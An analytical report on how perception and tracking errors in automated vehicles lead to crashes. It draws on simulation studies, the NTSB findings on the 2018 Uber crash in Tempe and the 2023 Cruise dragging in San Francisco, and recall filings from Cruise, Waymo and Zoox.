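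Simulation also suggests that the length of detection gaps matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a simulated car that follows another vehicle but detects it only intermittently. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, after which more frequent detection made no difference. The car could also avoid a collision at low detection rates as long as each gap was short. The 75% figure applies to that car-following task and would not carry over to a pedestrian who steps out at close range.

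*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case where a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and the miss rate were 10%, the probability of 14 in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴, which is negligible. If each miss instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another, as above, the probability is about 0.0055, or one in 180.

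### Injecting errors into simulated driving

Closed-loop simulation can test how an error affects a moving car. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied Pylot, a modular open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They took 100 runs that had gone normally and disturbed the output of one module at a time. For perception, they randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted each object's bounding box. Disturbances of up to 10% made 3% of the runs fail, and those of up to 50% made 19% fail.

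Shifting the points on predicted paths by up to 0.1 metres caused failures in 1% of runs, by up to 0.5 metres in 17%, and by up to 1 metre in 45%. A metre is roughly the space between a car and the edge of its lane, so an error that size can determine whether the planner finds a conflict. The test measured box errors as percentages and path errors in metres, which aren't comparable, so it doesn't establish that prediction is the weaker module.

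Random noise is also a mild test, because errors that change direction from frame to frame partly cancel out. The researchers therefore built a search for scenes in which one module's mistakes cause a crash. The search starts from four situations: joining a motorway, leaving one, and turning left or right at a junction without signals. It varies the weather and the routes and speeds of other vehicles, and favours variants that bring the car closer to a collision while the chosen module makes large errors and the others don't. A collision counts only if the chosen module was the only one in error during the half-second before it.

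In three-hour searches, the method found an average of 55 collisions due to perception alone across the four situations, 75 due to prediction, 72 due to planning and 14 due to control. The best of three other search methods found 18, 25, 34 and 7. In one of the perception cases, the car was turning left and perceived other vehicles as farther left than they were. The gap between them appeared safe, so the car kept accelerating and hit one.

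To check that they had found the right cause, Wang and colleagues reran the collisions attributed to perception, replacing the perception module's output with the true bounding boxes starting at the first error in that half-second. This prevented the collision in 89% of cases. In the rest, the later modules produced an unsafe decision despite correct input.

The counts measure how productive the search was, not how often such crashes would happen on a road. They also don't cleanly separate tracking failures from prediction failures. The perception score compares boxes with the true ones frame by frame, so an identity switch with accurate boxes wouldn't count as a perception error. The wrong forecast that followed would count as a prediction error instead, and some of the 75 prediction collisions may have started that way. The requirement that a crash be traced to a single module also excludes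 many crashes. In a six-hour run of one of the older search methods, 190 of the 265 collisions didn't meet this requirement, typically because several modules had gone wrong beforehand.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compared different errors in the same simulated traffic. A car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without signals, choosing a gap between five vehicles that have right of way and travel at up to 54 km/h. The simulation ran 8,695 times with ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 times with an additional error inserted between perception and control. Without the added errors, the odds of a collision were about 1 in 100.

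| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, relative to no inserted error |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle that isn't there | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Missing a vehicle was worse than detecting one that wasn't there, as expected when the task is to find a gap. But the effects varied widely within each type of error. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while rotating them to the left made no significant difference. Errors affecting the first vehicle multiplied the odds by six, but errors affecting the third cut them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these patterns to the layout and timing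 of their junction.

Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, and intermittent ones by 2.3. The true difference is probably larger, because fewer than a fifth of the runs set up for lasting errors would have contained one. The researchers set the chance of an error at between 1% and 50%, and for lasting errors they applied it only once per run. For intermittent errors they applied it about every 15 milliseconds. Even at the 50% setting, a vehicle would on average have disappeared for only about 30 milliseconds at a time, much less than in the clustered gaps described above.

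The researchers also report that inserted errors cut the average minimum distance between the cars from 8.6 metres to 7.0. That result is hard to interpret because the distance fell by about 1.6 metres when the chance of an error was only 1%, and by slightly less when it was 25%. Nearly all the lasting-error runs at the 1% setting would have been free of errors, so something else probably contributed to the fall. The collision figures are easier to interpret because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the chance of an error.

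### Errors that replanning absorbs

A planner recalculates its path many times a second, so a wrong decision lasts only until the track is right again. In the junction experiment, errors with a 1% or 5% chance of occurring didn't significantly change the odds of a collision. A delay of 0.29 seconds didn't either, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The braking example above has a similar threshold, between one reset and two. In both cases the car has a margin, and an error does no visible harm until it uses up that margin.

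Other errors are harmless because they concern objects that would not affect the car's action. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, found a way to identify them by asking what the planner would do if an object were present at a given place. If *S* is the set of objects the car has detected and π(*S*) is the action the planner chooses, the places that matter are those in the set

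*Z*(*S*) = { **x** : π(*S* ∪ {*o*ₓ}) ≠ π(*S*) }

where *o*ₓ is an imaginary object whose state, including its position, is **x**. In other words, the method adds an imaginary object and checks whether the action changes. For a simple braking controller, *Z* is a corridor ahead of the car. It depends on the car's speed and path, gets shorter once the car is slowing down, and is empty when the car is already braking as hard as it can.

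When the car is already braking hard, missing another pedestrian doesn't change the manoeuvre, but a false detection can still matter because it may be the reason for the braking. The method therefore also checks the detections that led to the current action. If two real objects each justify hard braking, the car can lose track of either one and still brake correctly.

The researchers used this method to decide which parts of a camera image to examine closely. Their system chose the same action as one that examined the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. Most of the image therefore did not affect the immediate decision. These figures measure agreement with another detector's output, which may itself be wrong. The imaginary objects also approach at one fixed speed, so the method can miss places where only a faster road user would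 affect the decision.

Even when replanning works, a late correction may require hard braking, which shifts some of the risk to the driver behind. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes rating errors in open-loop tests by the braking or steering needed to recover from them.

### What simulation cannot show

The researchers chose the errors or searched for them, so we can infer little about risk from a fivefold increase in the odds of a collision unless we know how often a real car misses a vehicle in that position for that long. Nascimento and colleagues say that their figures apply only to the junction and software they tested, and Wang and colleagues tested only one driving system in one simulator.

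In the *MoDitector* scenes, other vehicles follow preset routes and speeds, so they never sound a horn, brake to let the car in or swerve out of its way, as real drivers might. These reactions prevent some collisions and cause others. The junction experiment replaces the car's perception with the simulator's own record plus some noise, and its planner with a simple rule for choosing gaps. A more capable planner might detect that a vehicle had vanished from the middle of a junction and wait.

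*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reports an argument from work on automatic emergency braking that simulation may not need to be photorealistic if the simulated errors have the same main characteristics and probabilities as real ones. That seems right for questions about the planner, but the simulation is then only as good as its error data. Those data have to come from real driving and show how misses cluster and how they depend on occlusion.

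### Whether end-to-end driving removes the problem

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that many of these failures arise when the tracker passes its output to the prediction module, which uses it as if it were certain. A network trained as a whole can learn to rely less on information that is often wrong. Critics reply that such a network still has to track road users' movements, and that it makes the same mistakes internally, where engineers cannot find them. Experiments give some support to both sides.

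In *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021) tested whether prediction works better with or without tracks. They trained three networks on recordings from self-driving cars in Palo Alto to predict where road users would be over the next five seconds. All three received road users' positions over the past second on an overhead map. Two also had information from tracks about which positions belonged to which road user, and the third did not.

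With perfect tracks, the two networks that used them had average errors of 1.33 and 1.35 metres, slightly lower than the 1.38 metres of the network without tracks. The researchers then inserted identity switches at random. Once the chance of a switch exceeded about 0.8% per track, the network without tracks was more accurate. Switches that lasted to the end of a scene reduced accuracy much more than those lasting a single frame. When the two track-based networks used the output of a real tracker that had won a public competition, their errors rose to 1.48 and 1.49 metres, higher than that of the network without tracks.

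Identity information was most useful in crowded scenes, where the tracker was also least reliable. When road users were moving and within 4 metres of one another, the network without tracks lost more accuracy than the other two did with perfect tracks, because nearby positions are easy to mix up. But when the other two relied on the real tracker, the network without tracks was still the most accurate, with an error of 2.06 metres against 2.18 for one of them.

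This is good evidence that confidently assigning an object the wrong identity can be worse than assigning none, but it is weaker evidence for abandoning tracks. The track-based networks appear to have learned only from perfect tracks, so they would not have learned to discount bad ones. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest training on imperfect tracks as another remedy. Trackers have also improved since 2021, and the experiment scored forecasts on recorded data, without a planner or a moving car.

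Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a vehicle-following system on real roads in *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera*. Their car used one camera to follow another vehicle around a 1.5-kilometre route at under 6 metres per second. They compared a network trained as a whole with a version in which they trained perception first, then planning on its output.

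| Measure | Trained as a whole | Trained in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in following distance | 0.22 m | 0.41 m |
| Average sideways error | 0.14 m | 0.25 m |
| Response time | 87 ms | 124 ms |
| Uncomfortable jerks per kilometre | 3 | 15 |

When the lead vehicle accelerated from rest to 20 km/h, the staged system lost it, while the end-to-end system kept up. But a conventional system that had radar and received the lead vehicle's wheel speed by radio followed almost as closely, with an average error of 0.24 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for the end-to-end system. Much of the advantage of joint training may therefore come from coping better with poor measurements, a problem that better sensors also reduce.

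The end-to-end network also kept object state, since Zhang and colleagues trained it to estimate the lead vehicle's position, heading and speed as well as its own vehicle's path. It had only one vehicle to follow, so it could gain little from keeping track of which vehicle was which.

Their work also exposed a problem that end-to-end training can introduce, which researchers call causal confusion. The frames a network uses to estimate another vehicle's speed also show how the car itself has been moving, because the roadside shifts between frames. Drivers usually carry on as they were, so a network can score well in training by continuing at its current speed, and then fail to react when the vehicle in front brakes. The team dealt with this by removing everything except the lead vehicle from the image features before combining frames. That works for following one known vehicle, but a car in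 a city can't discard everything else, since the next hazard may come from the pavement.

The critics' point about inspection is harder to answer with driving scores. *MoDitector* could trace a crash to perception because Pylot exposes its bounding boxes, and could test that diagnosis by replacing them with correct ones. A network that outputs only steering and braking has no comparable intermediate output to replace. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also left end-to-end systems out of their map of how errors spread, so much less is known about how an error moves through them.

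Training the whole system together but still requiring it to output tracks, as Waymo does with its list of objects, keeps some of both advantages. The tracks must then reflect what the planner uses, because a network could output a correct track for a pedestrian and still plan a path that does not account for her. Neither the forecasting experiment nor the road test was designed to examine a pedestrian who disappears behind a van. The tests of SparseDrive indicated that an end-to-end network needs both memory and training labels that include hidden road users to handle that case.

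## Crash investigations of two cars that lost track of a pedestrian

Investigators have published software timelines, accurate to a fraction of a second, for two crashes in which an automated car lost track of a pedestrian and then hit her. The first crash killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The second seriously injured a woman in San Francisco in October 2023. In both cases, the car's sensors detected her well before the impact.

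### Tempe, March 2018

The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system built by Uber. One employee, whom Uber called the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Just before 10 pm, a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road ahead of the car, which was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the same speed as in the earlier braking example. The road had street lights but no pedestrian crossing at that point, and nothing stood between her and the car.

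The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object (from lidar) | Nowhere |
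| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, directly in its path |

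The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the pedestrian's class changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, adds that unknown objects had no goal. The software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

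The NTSB writes that the system "continued to track" the pedestrian until the crash, which is true in the sense that it nearly always had some object at her position. But the system restarted her tracking history each time it changed her classification, and none of its predictions showed her walking steadily across the road, as she was.

The lost history can't be the whole explanation, however. The software classified her as a bicycle continuously from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so it had up to a second of unbroken movement history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the assumption that bicycles follow lanes than to her recorded movement across one. The prediction at 1.2 seconds was the first to put her fully in the car's path, and it seems to have rested on the same assumption. She had walked into the car's lane by then,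 so the software predicted that she would ride along it.

Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road anywhere except at a marked crossing. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

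### The second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking force more abrupt than a set limit. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, which also gave the operator a chance to take over. The car did not sound an alert when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay guarded against reactions to ghost tracks, but it also slowed the response to real people.

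Suppression lasted from 1.2 seconds to 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that case the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Nearly all of the car's slowing before impact was for a right turn planned at the next junction.

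If only the delay had been removed, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph, because the software let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

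To stop within both limits, the car needed to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that point the software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so the planner had nothing to brake for. The tracking and prediction errors had therefore done most of their harm before the system recognised an emergency.

### Uber's simulation and the Volvo's own brakes

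After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object kept its history when its class changed. Uber also added crossing the road between junctions as a possible goal for pedestrians, stopped suppressing braking, and let the car brake hard to reduce an impact it could no longer avoid. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

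This result doesn't show how much keeping the history helped because, according to the NTSB, the new version also included other changes. It classified her correctly from a distance, so the new history rule may have had few or no class changes to handle. A more informative test would have changed only that rule and left the unstable classification in place. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on a crash whose details its engineers already knew.

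The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritize conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the benefit. But they show that she needed little extra time, since the simulated system began braking only 1.4 seconds before impact.

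### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. According to records, the phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking.

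It also found that the company's weak safety culture had contributed to the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the staff in each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In the reviews they did over about ten months, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

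The NTSB also criticised the software, but treated its flaws as a foreseeable limitation that Uber had failed to manage. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing between junctions, and their training covered it. The agency reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so the risk depends on what other safeguards are in place to catch them. That reasoning suits a test car with someone at the wheel, but it is much less reassuring for a robotaxi with nobody inside to correct the same software error.

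### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October, one of them and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman walked onto it against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

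Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main one, which mostly concerns Cruise's dealings with regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, which Cruise published with many passages blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two reports and challenged some of their conclusions.

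| Time before the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 38.3 s | The car detects her, classifies her as a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| 7.9 s | She steps onto the crossing while the car is accelerating through about 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 s | She leaves the car's lane, and its speed is now about 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic in front of her |
| 2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
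| 2.0 s | The car drops her track, and from here detects her only intermittently |
| 1.17 s | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 s | She lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| 0.3 s | The car classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0.25 s | The car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |

The tracking worked for more than 36 seconds, then broke down about a second after the Nissan hit her. The published version of Exponent's report doesn't explain why in any detail, but given how tracking normally works, her new positions may have fallen outside the tracker's gate for matching. The car had estimated her speed at 2.6 mph, and she was suddenly on the bonnet and then the roof of a vehicle moving at about 20 mph.

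Coasting would not have solved this, because a track that continued at her old speed would have stayed near the crossing while the Nissan carried her for about 1.7 seconds, or roughly 16 metres if it held its speed. A better memory might still have recorded that a vehicle had just hit a pedestrian and that she was close by in an unknown position, which would have been reason enough to slow down.

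The car eventually braked because it detected that something was occupying the space in front of it, not because it was tracking a pedestrian. This check is a useful backup because it works without classifying the object or knowing its past positions. In this crash, the detection came so late that braking cut the car's speed by only half a mile per hour before the impact.

### How a wrong track led to the drag

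After a collision, the car's next action depended partly on which side had been hit. The software determined this from its tracks just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors that the collision software used. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The track didn't match her actual position, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

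The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software didn't treat its position as suitable for stopping. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian and moved off again 0.05 seconds later.

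The Cruise car reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman underneath it. A camera on its left side recorded her feet and lower legs the whole time. Exponent found that the system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the first impact because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software registered as a malfunction. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre had connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was already pulling over.

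Exponent found that an error in the woman's tracked position contributed to Cruise's car dragging her, because it led the software to misjudge the impact. The software's intermittent classification of her did not contribute, because after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

### Who or what was to blame

Quinn Emanuel begins its conclusion with the Nissan, writing that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver". It adds that this is only part of what happened, because the Cruise car then dragged a woman who was already injured. In a blog post introducing the reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

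Exponent is more cautious about the first impact, which it says "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. It also argues that a human driver would probably not have stopped in time, because drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed then takes more than a second. But Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked what had happened before driving on.

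Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that the Nissan's driver behaved badly but argues that the Cruise car had the information it needed. It had tracked the woman as she stopped in a live traffic lane. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't consider that possibility when planning. Its camera then recorded the Nissan hitting her. Koopman writes that the car acted as if "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby, which seems wrong when a vehicle has just hit her a few feet away.

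The timing supports Koopman on the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided all contact if it had begun to brake no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, allowing for the delay in its brakes. The pedestrian landed in its lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly. A car would have had about 0.4 seconds to react if it responded to her separating from the Nissan, and 2.1 seconds if it responded to the Nissan hitting her. Exponent's statement that even responding to the Nissan hitting her might not have been enough is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Exponent also accepts that braking after the 0.78-second point could have made the impact less severe.

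A second criticism concerns how the car drove before anything went wrong. It accelerated for the whole 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, more than doubling its speed, because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to slow down or take other action as needed to protect that person, and the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman also argues that Exponent changes its standard of comparison to suit the situation, accepting machine-like confidence when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian but comparing the car with an ordinary human driver when it brakes late.

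Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes their admissions more credible than their excuses. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Even the number of cameras on the car is blacked out. Smith also objects to the shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" because it leaves out the driver who fled and Cruise's conduct afterwards.

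That conduct caused much of the harm to the company. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the drag, but Cruise did not point it out in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive. It found that Cruise had planned to show a video without explaining it, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees.

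### Comparing the two failures

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking failure | History discarded at each change of class | Track dropped after the Nissan hit her, then a wrong position at impact |
| Effect on the car's behaviour | No crossing predicted, so no early braking | Late braking, then a pullover instead of an emergency stop |
| Other software and design faults | Rigid assumptions about lanes, suppressed braking, Volvo's system switched off | No planning for a collision between others, a map error, movement without waiting for remote staff |
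| Human failures on the road | An operator watching her phone, a pedestrian crossing in front of traffic | A hit-and-run driver, a pedestrian crossing against the signal |

Both crashes involved track loss rather than a swap between two people, and no parked van or other obstacle hid the pedestrian as she approached. The Tempe car had a clear view throughout. In San Francisco, the important occlusion came at the end, when the car's own body blocked its sensors. The crashes are therefore strong evidence that a system can lose track of a person in plain view, but they are little evidence about pedestrians who walk behind something and reappear.

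Misclassifying the pedestrian was harmful in Tempe because the software used an object's class to determine whether to keep its history and which path to predict. In San Francisco, misclassification made no difference after the impact. A rule that treats every unidentified object near the car as a possible person would have helped in Tempe if the car had also kept the object's velocity. It would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because Cruise already had such a rule for collisions.

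The tracking failure also explains more of the Tempe crash than of the San Francisco one. In Tempe the car had 5.6 seconds to track a person walking at a steady pace, which is an ordinary tracking problem. A system that remembered her velocity and used it would probably have prevented the crash, even with the same inattentive operator. Tracking someone who is tumbling over a moving vehicle is much harder, and it may be unrealistic to expect an accurate position. The more avoidable failure in San Francisco was the decision to move again. The car had lost track of a pedestrian and hit something it couldn't identify, and it acted on a precise but wrong location for the impact. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including under the car, and that waiting briefly for remote staff is worth obstructing traffic.

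In both cars, a later part of the system used the track without any measure of how reliable it was, so it could not account for an unknown position or velocity. Uber's predictor treated an object with no history as stationary, although it had no basis for assuming the object was still. Cruise's collision software chose between stopping and driving on using a track that had been unreliable for about two seconds.

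### What two cases say about frequency

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, or around 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. The software was designed to discard an object's history whenever it reclassified the object, so it almost certainly did this on a great many of those trips without anyone noticing. Usually the object would have been far from the car's path, the software would have settled on a class in time, or the operator would have braked. The NTSB's data covered only the trip that ended in the crash, so the share of these resets that were dangerous is unknown.

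The crash records of Uber's fleet list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about a year and a half. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, a passing pedestrian damaged it. In another, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in the last, it hit a parked car after its operator had swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. In early 2018, these records showed no sign of trouble with pedestrians even though the fault was present in the software, so they were poor evidence that the tracking was safe.

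Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Even if that figure is accurate, one event is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. For one injury in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from one injury in about 900,000 miles to one in about 200 million.

Both companies changed their software after the crashes, so even an exact rate for the old versions would not apply to the new ones. A useful estimate would require counting, in logs of ordinary driving, how often the system lost or reset the track of a real pedestrian near the car's path, and measuring how long each failure lasted.

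## What recall filings and fleet records show

Companies don't have to publish how often their cars lose track of someone, so recall filings are the closest public substitute. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update, because the company owns every car. In two filings, cars detected the vehicle ahead but misjudged how it was moving.

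### A bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. The car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed down. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car began braking too late.

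This kind of error grows quickly. Suppose a bus is travelling at 8 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A prediction based on its old speed is wrong by 4 metres after two seconds and by 9 metres, about two car lengths, after three.

Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's history too readily, whereas Cruise's software relied on an outdated history of a bus. It should have given new measurements of the visible rear section more weight than its old estimate of the front. The rear's speed also indicated the front's, because two sections of one bus can't travel at different speeds for long. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release 70 days before the crash, and it updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash.

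The other filing concerns a tow truck in Phoenix that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle on 11 December 2023. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

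Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, which kept it at a constant angle and out of line with the truck. Vehicles normally travel in the direction they point, so the software may have predicted the pickup's path from its orientation. For a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second and angled 20 degrees away from its real path, this method produces a sideways error of 3.4 metres every second, roughly the width of a lane. The software could just as easily have assumed that the pickup would swing into line behind the truck, which would also have put its predicted position outside the Waymo car's lane. Waymo doesn't specify which mistake the software made. The pickup's recent movement was a better guide than its orientation or its connection to the truck.

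The software had detected the bus and the pickup but relied on the wrong evidence about how they were moving. Neither company's filing describes a lost track, so even a tracker that never deleted one could have made both errors.

The second impact with the pickup also shows how a fleet differs from human drivers. If one driver misjudges an odd-looking tow, the next may well judge it correctly, but cars running identical software are likely to repeat the mistake whenever they meet the same situation. A rare fault can therefore cause several crashes in one afternoon.

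### Lost tracks and hidden people

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has made the clearest admission of track loss. On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, someone riding an electric scooter hit a stopped, empty Zoox car and fell next to it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, the software could fail to detect a person lying in certain places beside the car, and the car could then move.

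Zoox wrote that "loss of VRU tracking" (losing track of a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist) was highly unlikely in a moving vehicle. It added that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But this car still began to move just after a scooter hit it. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 had also stopped and then started moving again.

Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 that is closer to the case of the woman behind the van. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.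 Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

The software may have lost track of the officer, or it may have kept tracking the officer but dropped the instruction to wait. A track doesn't normally include such an instruction, so even perfect tracking of the hidden officer would not have kept the car still unless the system also stored the signal. The public accounts are enough to call this a failure of memory during an occlusion, but not to establish that the tracker caused it.

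On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), doesn't mention tracking. Remembering the child could have made the car slow down earlier, but only if it had observed the child before the SUV hid them.

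Animals can also disappear into a car's blind area. In October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat. The company said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. The Zoox incident and the Cruise dragging also happened as a car moved off from a stop. Three cases are too few to establish that pulling away is unusually dangerous, but a stationary car can usually wait while it checks the space around and beneath it.

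### Correct tracks and wrong predictions

Some filings describe a car that apparently tracked an object correctly but wrongly predicted its movement. In Las Vegas in April 2025, a Zoox car on a road with a speed limit above 40 mph collided with a car that had edged out of a driveway and stopped. The Zoox car had planned its path around what Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes as "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane.

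This is a prediction failure, although an outdated velocity estimate could produce the same result. A car that creeps forward and stops is hard to predict even when it is tracked accurately, because its recent movement fits both going and waiting. The planner might have slowed down if the prediction had given reasonable weight to both possibilities.

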